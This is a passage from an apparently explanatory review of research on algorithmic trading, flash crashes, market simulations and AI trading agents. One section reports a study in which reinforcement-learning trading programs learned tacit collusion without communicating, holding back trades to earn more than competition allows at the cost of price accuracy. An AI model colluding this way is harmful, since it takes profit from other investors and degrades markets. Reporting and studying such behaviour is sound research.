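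The staggered switch matters to the result. When the same researchers simply compared message traffic with spreads from 2001 to 2005, shares had narrower spreads in months with more messages, but the relationship reversed once they removed changes common to the whole market.

A later Canadian rule had roughly the opposite effect. Regulators began to charge trading firms according to the messages they sent, and high-frequency traders sent about 20% fewer. In *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), Korajczyk and Murphy found that, for big investors, the part of the trading cost that grows with trade size fell by about 15%, while the fixed part rose by about three basis points. The two effects cancel out when the size-related part is 20 basis points. Trades with a larger impact became cheaper when fast traders were less active, and smaller ones became more expensive.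 The gains from automation therefore depend on who is trading, and the average spread mostly reflects small trades.

### Forty-two markets and higher volatility

The New York study covers one exchange in one year. Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020), in *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, used data from 42 share markets between 2001 and 2011, with about 21,500 companies in an average year. They needed an event that was similar in every market, so they chose the start of co-location, a service that lets trading firms place their computers next to the exchange's own. Twenty-two of the markets introduced it in that period. The researchers estimated how much co-location raised algorithmic trading, again measured through messages, and used only that increase to explain changes in the market.

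They did this share by share, comparing the year before co-location with the year after in the markets that adopted it. They also did it with daily averages for all 42 markets, using those without co-location as a comparison.

| Measure | Effect of more algorithmic trading, share by share | Effect, market by market |
|---|---|---|
| Effective spread | −0.705 | −0.045 |
| Daily price range | +1.246 | +0.060 |
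| Variance of ten-minute returns (logarithm) | +1.564 | +0.076 |
| Large investors' shortfall | −0.116 | −0.024 |

In the first column, a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading narrows the effective spread by 0.705 standard deviations. The shortfall is the gap between the price at the start of the day and the average price an investor gets, so a smaller gap is better for the investor.

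Both columns show that more algorithmic trading made trading cheaper, including for large investors, and made prices more volatile. If both columns use the same scale, as seems likely, the share-by-share effects are 5 to 21 times larger. They are also extrapolations, because co-location raised algorithmic trading by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Its introduction therefore narrowed the effective spread by about 0.08 standard deviations and widened the price range by 0.13. The market-level figures are probably the better guide to size, because they account for changes that affected all markets at once, such as the financial crisis of 2008.

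Higher volatility need not be bad, since prices that absorb news faster also move faster. But when Boehmer and colleagues held constant how efficient each share's prices were, volatility still rose with algorithmic trading. It also rose on days without news about the company, though less than on days with news. Nor did the higher volatility come with more liquidity. On days when algorithmic trading went with more volatility, it also tended to go with wider spreads, although the correlations were weak, between 0.01 and 0.14.

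Hagströmer and Nordén (2013), however, found that market-making programs reduced volatility in 30 Swedish shares, and Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found something similar for fast trading in American shares. The conflicting results are compatible if programs that supply liquidity reduce volatility and some of the others do not, since a count of messages does not distinguish between them. A remaining weakness is that exchanges may introduce co-location along with other upgrades, and no statistical method can then identify which of them made prices more volatile.

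The benefits also varied with company size. For the smallest third of companies, algorithmic trading did not measurably reduce large investors' costs, and ten-minute volatility rose more than for the largest third.

### Similar programs in currency trading

Message traffic is a rough measure of trading by programs. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) uses records from the currency trading platform EBS that show, minute by minute, whether a person or a computer was on each side of a trade. The data run from 2003, when EBS first allowed computers to trade directly, to 2007, when computers took part in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

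The researchers inferred whether the programs behaved alike from who traded with whom. Two programs that are both trying to buy euros at the same moment cannot trade with each other, so similar programs should trade with each other less often than random matching predicts. Suppose people post 70% of the prices on the platform and computers post 30%. If matching were random, both people and computers would accept a person's price in 70 of every 100 trades. If people did so but computers accepted a person's price in 85 of every 100, computers would be trading with each other half as often as expected. Dividing the computers' ratio, 85/15, by the people's ratio, 70/30, gives 2.4, compared with 1 under random matching.

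Chaboud and colleagues report in their 2013 draft that this number was above 1 on more than 95% of days in all three currency pairs. The result doesn't strictly prove that the programs were alike, because similar behaviour among people would also raise the number. But that explanation is less plausible, because people still did most of the trading and very many of them would have had to follow the same strategy. The number was highest for euro-yen, where traders knew that many programs were after the same opportunity.

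That opportunity was triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 120 yen, a euro should cost 156 yen. If it trades at 156.10, a program can buy a euro with dollars, sell it for yen and change the yen back into dollars, gaining about 0.06%. Chances to gain at least 0.01% this way existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time by 2007. The researchers estimated that a typical rise in the similarity of the programs removed about 1.5 seconds of such mispricing per minute, when one to two seconds per minute was normal. A typical rise in the programs' overall share of trading removed only 0.2 seconds per minute.

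This is the best evidence that similar programs can be good for a market. The programs all bought what was too cheap, so together they corrected the price faster. Programs that all sell because the price has fallen are just as similar but have the opposite effect. Chaboud and colleagues found no significant effect of similarity on the short-term volatility of each currency pair.

According to the published abstract, similar strategies do not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average". The sample ends in 2007, so it also gives little evidence of how the programs would have behaved in the autumn of 2008.

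### Extreme moves in one share and in many

An average can hide what happens at the worst moments, so some researchers study only those moments. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) asked whether high-frequency traders can be relied on to supply liquidity when prices move sharply. These firms have no obligation to do so, and critics have long claimed that they withdraw when others need them.

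Brogaard and colleagues studied the largest 0.1% of ten-second price moves in Nasdaq trading in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency traders took the other side of these moves and absorbed the surplus of orders from slower traders. FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, a summary of an earlier draft, adds that the same firms took more liquidity than they supplied in normal times, so they became more helpful under stress. According to the 2014 abstract on beSpacific, they were especially active when the price did not come back afterwards, which is when a supplier of liquidity loses money. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders triggered the moves.

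When several shares jumped together, however, the high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. A simple risk limit could produce this. Suppose a firm trades shares in 100 companies and limits its total position to $10 million. If one share plunges, the firm can easily buy $2 million of it. If all 100 plunge, the same limit lets it buy only $100,000 of each before it has to stop, and after that it may need to sell.

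A trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so the largest one in a thousand moves occur about twice a day in each share, and most of them were far from crashes. The results may also depend on the time scale. In *HFTs and Flash Events* (2019), Desagre, Laly and colleagues examined 1.5-second moves in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. They found that high-frequency traders made these moves significantly worse and that slower traders helped prices recover, which contradicts Brogaard and colleagues, though some of the 2019 study's other measures of the fast traders' behaviour were ambiguous. The two studies could both be right if firms sell into a fall during its first second and buy during the next nine.

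Anand and Venkataraman (2016) also found that fast market makers on the Toronto exchange tended to withdraw at the same time under difficult conditions, which made the supply of liquidity more fragile. Studying each firm separately would not have revealed this pattern, because any one of them might have had good reasons to leave.

### Price spikes too fast for people

The case for hidden fragility begins with price moves too fast for a person to see. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for such moves in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They counted a crash or spike when a price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction and moved by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

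A person needs roughly a second to notice and react to a danger. Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of the events changed at about that duration. They took this as a sign that only programs take part in shorter events, crowding into the same few strategies. Many of the events were in the shares of large financial companies, and the number rose in the run-up to the 2008 crisis. If this reading is right, the market had small breakdowns many times a day while the average spread looked excellent.

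Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) proposed a more mundane explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined the four most volatile months of the same period and traced about two thirds of the events to one type of order, the intermarket sweep order. American rules stop an exchange from trading at a price worse than the best one displayed on any other exchange, but they don't protect the offers behind that best price. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader take everything down to a chosen price on one exchange at once, provided the trader also sends orders to the better prices displayed elsewhere.

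Suppose an exchange shows bids for 100 shares each at $50.00, $49.95, $49.85, $49.70 and $49.55. A sweep order to sell 500 shares takes them all, and the last trade is 0.9% below the first. In an order book this thin, one seller can cause such a drop without any program reacting to another.

The two accounts imply different dangers, because a chain reaction could grow as each round of selling triggers the next, whereas a sweep order ends when it is filled. Golub, Keane and Poon identified the type of order directly, while Johnson's group inferred a crowd of programs from the shape of a distribution, so the single-order explanation is better supported for most of these events. Part of what looks like interaction among many programs is a side effect of a trading rule. Even a single order can do harm, though. Golub's group also found that liquidity suffered afterwards, and a market in which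 a modest order can move a price by nearly 1% is thin, whoever sends the order.

### How much trading sets off more trading

Another approach tries to measure the feedback on ordinary days. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) uses a model from earthquake research, in which each shock temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks. Here the shocks are changes in the price of the E-mini. Some changes arrive by themselves, for instance because of news, and each change triggers n others on average, where n is called the branching ratio. The branching ratio is related to the feedback gain, but it counts price changes, while the gain measures how far the price falls.

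The formula for the gain applies here too, so one spontaneous change leads to about 1.4 changes in all if n is 0.3, 3.3 if n is 0.7, and an endless chain if n is 1. Filimonov and Sornette estimated that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to above 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which would mean that more than two thirds of price changes were reactions to earlier ones. They also compared the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with 27 April 2010, when a downgrade of Greek debt drove shares down. On the day of the flash crash n climbed towards 1, but on the day of the downgrade it did not. If that held generally, n could distinguish falls caused by news from falls driven by reactions to earlier price changes.

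Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud objected in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to 1 throughout. The disagreement is about how long the effect of a price change lasts. Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to windows lasting minutes and assumed that the effect fades quickly. Hardiman and his co-authors found that it fades slowly and can last for days.

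Suppose each price change triggers 0.95 others on average in both 1998 and 2007. If only a third of those follow within the window in 1998, a short-window estimate gives 0.32. If trading speeds up so that three quarters follow within the window by 2007, it gives 0.71. The estimate more than doubles even though the market is equally reflexive in both years. On this view, automation made reactions faster but not more numerous.

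Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that a ratio near 1 can be an error. A formula that Hardiman and Bouchaud suggested in 2014 can be used to check this. If price changes trigger each other, the number in a long window has a variance equal to its mean divided by (1−n)², where n is the ratio. A market with no triggering could still have quiet windows that average 60 changes and an equal number of busy windows that average 140. The overall mean would be 100. The variance would be 1,700, of which 100 comes from chance and 1,600 from the difference between quiet and busy windows. The formula then gives n = 0.76, so ordinary changes in how busy the market is can look like feedback.

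The dispute is unresolved, and the two estimates give opposite answers on whether automation has brought the E-mini closer to instability. Even a ratio reliably near 1 would be hard to use as a warning. It counts upward and downward changes alike, so a price that moves back and forth between two values all day has a high ratio. And if the ratio has been near 1 since 1998, the market has had only one afternoon like that of 6 May 2010 in that time.

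### Races between programs

Price data show only trades and orders that succeeded. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the full record of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including attempts to trade or cancel that came too late. This let them see who lost the races to trade on or cancel outdated offers, which Budish had described in earlier theoretical work.

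*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) reports about one race per minute in each of the hundred largest shares. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of all trading volume. The average race was worth half of the smallest price step, but races add up to roughly $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. The paper estimates that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. This is consistent with the New York findings, since programs can make trading cheaper and still leave it more expensive than it could be.

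Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. If the same firms also supply much of the liquidity, there are few independent suppliers, even in a market with thousands of participants. The London data cannot show whether those six would leave together in a crash.

### How often flash crashes happen

The answer depends almost entirely on the definition.

| What counts as an event | Market and period | Frequency |
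|---|---|---|
| Ten price changes in one direction, over 0.8% within 1.5 seconds | American shares, 2006 to early 2011 | About 14 a day |
| The largest one in a thousand ten-second moves | Nasdaq shares, 2008 and 2009 | About two a day per share, by definition |
| A price that stays at the edge of its permitted band and halts trading | American shares and funds, 2015 | 39 on a typical day |
| A short, explosive trend in the price, most of which reverse | Several large futures markets | About one a week |
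| A fall of 5% in a whole share market within minutes, without news and mostly reversed | The E-mini, since 7 May 2010 | None |

The weekly figure comes from *The Drift Burst Hypothesis*, in which Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2022) developed a test for such trends. They regard the famous crashes as large examples of events that occur regularly in markets.

Most published counts of the smallest events use data from before 2013, when price bands for individual shares came into force, so they do not give today's rate. The bands should have had little effect on events of this size, because a move of 0.8% stays well inside them.

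For large events, a different difficulty is deciding what counts as news. On 7 April 2025, a false report that the United States would pause its new tariffs sent the S&P 500 up by several percent within minutes, and the index lost most of that gain when the White House denied the story. Programs that read headlines probably took part. The move was large and reversed quickly, but it was a response to news, even though the news was false.

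### What 4,100 quiet days can rule out

About 4,100 trading days passed between the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and early October 2026. Even if nothing like it recurred in the E-mini, a short calculation shows that such a record would be weak evidence that the problem is solved.

Suppose such a crash has the same chance p every day, independent of other days. The chance of 4,100 days without one is then (1−p)^4,100. A value of p is ruled out at 95% confidence if it makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1−p)^4,100 equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 0.00073. With about 252 trading days in a year, this is 0.18 crashes a year, or one every 5.4 years. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n trials without an event.

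| True frequency of a crash like 2010 | Chance of seeing none in 4,100 days |
|---|---|
| One every 3 years | 0.4% |
| One every 5.4 years | 5% |
| One every 10 years | 20% |
| One every 20 years | 44% |
| One every 50 years | 72% |

The record therefore rules out a crash every three years but is consistent with one every ten or twenty. Counting the morning of 24 August 2015 as a similar event gives one crash in 4,100 days and raises the upper limit on the crash rate to one every 3.4 years.

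The calculation generously treats the market of 2011 as the same as today's, although the programs, the firms and the rules have changed. If only the last five years resemble the present, there are 1,260 relevant trading days, too few to rule out a crash every 20 months.

It also treats all days as equally dangerous, but markets were already nervous on the morning of 6 May 2010. Suppose crashes of this kind can happen only on nervous days, and one day in 20 is nervous. Then only about 205 of the 4,100 days in the record are informative, and the upper limit is 1.5% per nervous day. In a crisis year with 60 such days, the chance of a crash could be as high as 58% and still be consistent with everything observed since 2010.

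Seismologists also have few large events to study, so they extrapolate from the many small ones. Doing the same with the many small events in markets would work only if small and large events have the same cause. Golub, Keane and Poon's evidence suggests that many of the sub-second spikes came from one order sweeping one exchange. If so, the frequency of those spikes can't be used to estimate how often thousands of programs sell together.

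## Experiments in simulated and laboratory markets

Researchers can simulate a market on a computer and run the same afternoon thousands of times instead of waiting decades for more crashes. They know every trader's rule, and they can remove one group of traders and run the afternoon again, which is impossible with the real crash of 6 May 2010. A simulated market is therefore a system-level test of how large numbers of programs behave together in a shared environment. But the researchers also choose who else trades in it, including the buyers who end a crash, and that choice can determine the result.

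### Building a market out of rules

In an agent-based model, each trader is a small program with its own rule, and prices result from the trades between them. Kim and Markowitz built an early one in 1989 to study the crash of 1987. Some of their investors kept a fixed share of their wealth in stocks, so they bought as prices fell, while others followed portfolio insurance and sold. Prices swung more widely as the portfolio insurers' share of the market grew.

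Newer models include a full order book. The modeller gives each kind of trader a rule, an average interval between orders and often a limit on its position, and a matching program fills the orders by price and time, as an exchange does. The modeller then calibrates the model by adjusting the unknown numbers until simulated prices share a few statistical properties with real ones. In most real markets, the direction of one price change does little to predict the next, turbulent periods come in clusters, and very large moves are far more common than a bell curve suggests. Matching these properties makes a model plausible for ordinary days, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is right about crashes, because the calibration data usually contain no crashes.

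Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues built a simulated E-mini market in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (2012). The table gives the version that Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge later adapted in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018).

| Type of trader | Number | Average time between actions | Position limit | Reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,500 | 2 hours | None | Nothing |
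| Fundamental buyers and sellers | 2,500 | 1 minute | None | One-sided order flow |
| Opportunistic | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 120 | A random signal |
| Market maker | 320 | 20 seconds | 120 | One-sided order flow |
| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 120 | Imbalance in the order book |
| Distressed seller | 1 or more | 10 seconds | None | Market volume |

None of the simulated traders forecasts or learns. Their behavior is modeled on the account groups that Kirilenko and colleagues identified in the exchange's records, which included 16 high-frequency traders. The simulation also has 16, and they account for about 46 of the roughly 118 actions in an average second. The distressed seller copies the program that sold in proportion to trading volume on 6 May 2010.

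With that seller added, the simulated price falls and recovers much as the real one did. This match is not fully independent evidence, because the modellers took the traders' rules from a study of the same crash. The simulation does show that traders following these rules and one large volume-following order can produce such a crash and recovery without any program malfunctioning.

A model that produces crashes on demand can also help researchers search for warning signs, which is nearly impossible with one real crash. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) looked for order book measures that change before a simulated crash, then checked them against real order records from two futures exchanges. They concluded that such indicators can reliably signal a likely crash about one minute ahead. Their usefulness would depend on the number of false alarms. Ten years of share trading contain about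 980,000 minutes. If an indicator gave a false alarm in one minute out of 10,000, and a real crash came once in ten years, there would be about 98 false alarms for each real crash.

### Crashes that start by chance

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) simulated a market with and without high-frequency traders to test whether they cause flash crashes. The market has 10,000 slow traders, who act every 20 minutes on average. Each switches between buying when the price is below its estimate of true value and following the trend, depending on which has been more profitable. Each of the 100 high-frequency traders acts only when the price has just moved by more than its own threshold.

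Each run covers 1,200 one-minute sessions, or about three days of share trading. The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes as a crash. Across 50 runs, the full market averaged 8.8 crashes per run. Without the high-frequency traders, there were no crashes and price swings were a quarter as large. Both versions matched the statistical features of ordinary markets.

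This is weaker evidence against high-frequency trading than it sounds because of how crashes arise in the model. A high-frequency trader that becomes active is equally likely to buy or sell, whether the price has risen or fallen. The price changes needed to activate the 100 traders are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so a 2% move activates about ten of them. The chance that at least eight of ten sell is 5.5%, and since they place large orders at prices up to 1% beyond the best waiting offer, that is enough to push the price down sharply if the slow traders happen to be on the other side. After a 10% move, about 50 traders are active, and the chance that at least 40 of them sell is about one in 84,000. About half of them buy, and the price recovers.

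The model's mechanism is real, but it depends on small numbers and has little to do with feedback between programs. The model matches ordinary price movements well but overstates the frequency of crashes by a factor of thousands. It produces nearly three a day, while the real E-mini has had nothing like 6 May 2010 since.

High-frequency traders cancel most of their orders quickly, and regulators have considered charging them for it. In an experiment on cancelled orders, Jacob Leal and colleagues varied how long an unfilled order stays in the order book.

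| Minutes before a high-frequency order expires | Flash crashes per run | Average length of a crash in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

When orders stay in the book longer, crashes are rarer because fast traders take less advantage of slow ones. But old sell orders also remain in the book at crash prices, and they have to be cleared before the price can recover. A charge on cancellations would therefore make crashes rarer but longer. The decline in the middle column is probably steeper than it appears, because the averages seem to include only runs that had a crash. An average crash count over all 50 runs would be a multiple of 0.02, but the unrounded figures for 5 and 10 minutes are 3.095 and 2.138.

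### A gap in speed

*The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England paper, models a market with only five traders, who react to each other. One trades at random. A fundamental trader buys below its estimate of true value and sells above it. A momentum trader sells after a fall and buys after a rise, up to a limit. Two market makers post offers to buy and sell, and they offer less and widen their spreads when the price has been moving.

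The researchers adjusted five of the model's parameters until its prices resembled the pound's exchange rate against the dollar on 3 October 2016, four days before the sterling flash episode. About half of the simulated days matched the real one on all eight statistical features they compared. In this version, the market makers act about every four seconds, the fundamental trader every seven and the momentum trader every 33. Prices are stable, even though the momentum trader sells and the market makers pull back when prices fall.

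They then made the momentum trader and one of the market makers faster, and flash episodes appeared. In one simulated episode, a large random sale moved the price down. The fast market maker cut its offers, the momentum trader sold to the slow market maker, and each round made the next one worse until the fundamental trader next checked the price. These episodes became more frequent as the gap in speed grew. Speeding up only the momentum trader or only the market maker did not cause the largest episodes.

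The reason is how many times the fast traders act before a buyer arrives. In the calibrated version, the momentum trader acts once for every five actions of the fundamental trader. If it acted in nine seconds out of ten, it would act six times for each action of the fundamental trader. All five traders follow the same rules in the stable and unstable markets, so testing any one of them alone would give the same result in both.

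However, the calibration covers only the stable version. Kårvik and colleagues chose the speeds that produce flash episodes rather than estimating them from data on how much faster real programs are than real investors. The fundamental trader also checks the price at the same rate during a collapse, although a real person or program might check more often. If crashes simply became more common as fast traders sped up, we would expect more of them in the E-mini since 2010. The lack of an increase is weak evidence against the model, because exchanges and firms added safeguards in the same period.

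The researchers also tested a circuit breaker that stops trading for five minutes if the price moves more than 1.5 standard deviations within a minute. For the five minutes after the halt, all five traders have the same chance to act. Flash episodes became rarer, but this result is partly built into the model, because the equal-chance rule removes the speed gap that causes the episodes while it lasts. The model also has one asset on one exchange, so a halt cannot leave a market maker unable to hedge, as halts did in funds on 24 August 2015. Kårvik and colleagues also note that real traders would change their behaviour if they knew a halt was near, which the model's traders cannot do.

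### How distress spreads between funds

Paulin and colleagues combined the E-mini traders described above with a network of investment funds that hold shares with borrowed money. The funds have to sell in a simulated order book, where the price impact depends on who is still willing to buy. Most earlier models of this kind assumed that each sale moves the price by a fixed amount.

The funds all borrow from one bank and can fall into the loss spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen described. The bank makes a fund sell only when the fund's leverage, the ratio of its borrowing to its own capital, rises too far above its starting level. A fund with $10 million of its own and $40 million borrowed has a leverage of 4. If the bank's limit is 5, the fund does not have to sell after a 2% fall in its shares. After a fall of more than 4%, it has to sell some of everything it owns, and other funds that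 hold the same shares lose money as a result.

A flash crash in one share can spread to others even if it reverses within minutes, because the loan terms can force funds to sell other shares before it does. Paulin and colleagues found that the danger depended heavily on how the trading programs behaved, how strictly funds and lenders managed leverage, and who held what. Their results suggest that precautions before a crash may work better than intervention during one, because the distress spreads so quickly.

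They also found that in some circumstances the market became more stable when funds crowded into the same shares. This contradicts the usual advice and the formula for correlated failures, in which similarity always makes bad days worse. The formula leaves out the network through which shocks spread. If many funds hold the same few shares, a shock to those shares hits all of them, but a shock elsewhere has fewer routes to spread. Whether crowding helps therefore depends on which shares the shock hits.

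Several assumptions make the simulated funds more fragile than real ones. They have no spare cash, they sell aggressively when the bank demands it, and outside investors never put in new money. Other assumptions make them less fragile. All shares are equally liquid, futures do not link the shares together, and the bank does not tighten its terms in turbulent markets. These errors may not cancel out, so the results are better evidence about which features matter than about how often real funds would fail.

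### People and programs in one room

In a laboratory market, people trade for small amounts of real money. The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs, and so knows the efficient price in advance. Earlier experiments had found that groups of only people usually come close to that price, and so do groups of only simple programs.

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM had programs and people trade in the same market in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001). The programs consistently earned more than the people. Many trades also took place far from the efficient price, and this persisted. The researchers had not expected these inefficient trades, because each group had done well in separate tests among its own kind.

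Markets that mix people and programs can also price assets better. In *Arbitrage Bots in Experimental Asset Markets*, Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat let people trade two related assets alongside a program that profited from gaps between the assets' prices. Every version of the program brought the two prices closer together, but only the version that posted offers for others to accept also brought them closer to true value. In every version, the program's profits came out of the people's earnings.

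People may also behave differently just because they think programs are present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) varied only what participants expected and found clearly smaller price bubbles among those who expected to trade with algorithms. The simulations above leave out this effect, since their slow traders follow the same rules whoever else is in the market. If people become more careful around programs, human buyers might hold back when prices fall, or might not push prices so high beforehand.

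None of these experiments reproduces a flash crash. A few students with small sums at stake are poor substitutes for firms that can lose their capital in seconds. Laboratory experiments are most useful for identifying which human reactions a simulation should include.

### Programs that learn to cooperate

The programs described so far follow fixed rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that have worked well. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it slightly towards each new result. The designer does not choose the strategy, so nobody can tell from the code what it will be before the program has been trained alongside others.

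In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several such programs into a simulated market where each knew what an asset was worth. A market maker saw only the total of all orders and raised the price when purchases increased. The programs learned to earn more than competition would allow, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

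Two informed traders can earn more if both buy less than they would when competing. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1. If the traders compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and earns about $11,100, and the price rises by $6.67. If each holds back to 2,500 shares, each earns $12,500 and the price rises by only $5. The price then reflects half of what they know instead of two thirds.

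Each trader could earn even more, about $14,100, by buying 3,750 shares while the other holds back. Dou and his co-authors found two reasons the programs did not do this. When there was little random trading, an unusually large price move showed that somebody had traded heavily, and the programs had learned to respond by trading heavily themselves for a while, which made the deviation unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not punish deviations this way, but they still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order did badly by chance, the program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that large orders are profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all traded too little.

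Collusion does not cause a flash crash by itself, but it does make prices less accurate. The second mechanism also shows how programs can become alike without sharing data or code, because they learn in the same way. The finding probably depends on a stable environment. Q-learning programs in studies of this type commonly repeat the same situation hundreds of thousands of times or more before their behavior settles, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long.

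### When is it safe to stay in a fund?

Investors find it harder to cooperate when a fund must sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave. Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund that pays in full anyone who leaves early. To raise $100 quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth $125, and the rest grow by 10%. If nobody leaves, everyone ends with $110. If two leave, the others get $103 each, and if three leave, they get $98. Staying is therefore better only for an investor who expects at most two others to leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and the second is a run.

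In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had programs play the investors in a game like this. Some programs used Q-learning, and the others were language models that reasoned from a description of the decision. As theory predicts, all the programs left when the fund's investments were clearly bad and stayed when they were clearly good. In between, the Q-learning programs settled on one sharp cut-off and acted together. Copies of the language models with the same instructions, however, formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed.

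The researchers then added a small chance that the investment would fail completely, and raised the payoff when it succeeded so that the average return stayed the same. The language models calculated the average and behaved as before. The Q-learning programs began to leave the fund together even when it was sound and they would have been better off staying.

The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after the person who touches a hot stove once and never goes near one again. Suppose staying gains $10 nine times out of ten and loses $40 the tenth time, for an average gain of $5, while leaving gains a certain $3. A Q-learning program has a score of 5 for staying and moves it a fifth of the way towards each new result, so one failure takes the score to −4. The program then leaves except when it experiments, and the score for staying changes only when it stays again. It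 takes four good results in a row to bring the score back above 3, or about 400 rounds if the program experiments once in a hundred, and one more failure undoes the recovery. Once many programs leave, staying actually becomes the worse choice for the rest.

When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's quality, the language models agreed more, because the estimates gave them a common basis for guessing what others would do. The Q-learning programs disagreed more, and some kept leaving the fund when all would have gained by staying. Whether diverse information helps prevent runs therefore depends on how the programs decide.

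This experiment has no market price or trading, only a choice to stay or leave. It also has no human investors, who often know the conventions others follow. The runs of the Q-learning programs also depend on how little the programs experiment. With more experimentation, a program would recover from bad luck sooner. The difference between the two methods is the more robust result, because the researchers put both through the same game.

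### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Traders herd when they ignore what they know and copy the trades of others.

To illustrate the logic of these experiments, suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal odds. Traders act one after another, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. After two traders have bought, the odds that the asset is worth $100 are 0.49 to 0.09, and the price rises to $84. The next trader's hint indicates $0. Given all three hints, the asset is worth $70 on average, which is less than the price, so the trader should sell even though both earlier traders bought.

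The language models followed their own hints more often than the people in the original experiments did. Hansen and Lee concluded that trading on AI advice could lead to fewer of the bubbles that crowds create. In a version where copying others was profitable, the models copied when explicitly told to maximise profit. The models also showed traces of human bias in some other variations.

This result is reassuring about only one cause of crashes, which is traders copying one another. In the experiment, each trader gets a separate hint, and the errors in the hints are unrelated. If real trading agents read the same news and the same prices, they can all sell at once without copying one another. Ross and colleagues found that different language models made similar decisions in that situation. A test of herding cannot detect this kind of similarity because it gives the agents different information.

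### Four hundred agents and one crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied agents that all see the same price. They first measured how three language models trade, giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 short market descriptions each, three times over. Every description included recent price changes and a position of 300 shares that the model had either just bought or was losing 3% on. The model had to answer with an order to buy, sell or hold.

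Without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was losing money. After a fall, Gemini often bought if the position was new (in up to 67% of cases) but sometimes sold if it was losing. Each of these habits is defensible for a single investor, since cutting losses and buying after a fall are both common rules.

The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for one asset with a true value of $100. The agents each held 300 shares and decided once in every four-minute period, though not all in the same second. Four minutes is about how long a published multi-agent trading system took to decide. In the most relevant test, which resembled 6 May 2010, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, enough to lower the price by 9.2% with no agents in the market.

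| Agents in the market | Largest fall with DeepSeek's habits | With Gemini's | With Luna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

A smaller sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6% on its own and by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market. No agent malfunctioned and nobody attacked the market. Because each habit rests on only nine answers for each situation, the researchers redrew those answers at random many times. The 17.3% figure mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

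Luna's agents had no effect because Luna does not trade on price changes alone. This behavior depends on the instructions as much as on the model. When the researchers gave each agent one of five investor personalities, a fifth of the Luna agents became momentum traders, who sell as prices fall. Four hundred of them deepened the crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

In another condition the agents also received a false report of bad news about the company. All three models usually sold their whole position, so a few hundred agents were enough to cause a crash with no outside seller. Requiring a second source to confirm a report before agents could act on it prevented these crashes, but had no effect on those that started with a price fall.

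### What the result depends on

The simulated buyers follow a formula. They buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below its true value of $100, and they never run out of money or stop buying as the price falls. If an outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, the price stops falling at $9.17 below true value, where the buyers also buy 733 a second. The 9.2% crash is therefore almost entirely a result of setting the buying rate at 80. The agents sell another 120,000 shares over four minutes, or 500 a second, which lowers the price by a further $6.25 and accounts for most of the increase from 9.2% to 17.3%.

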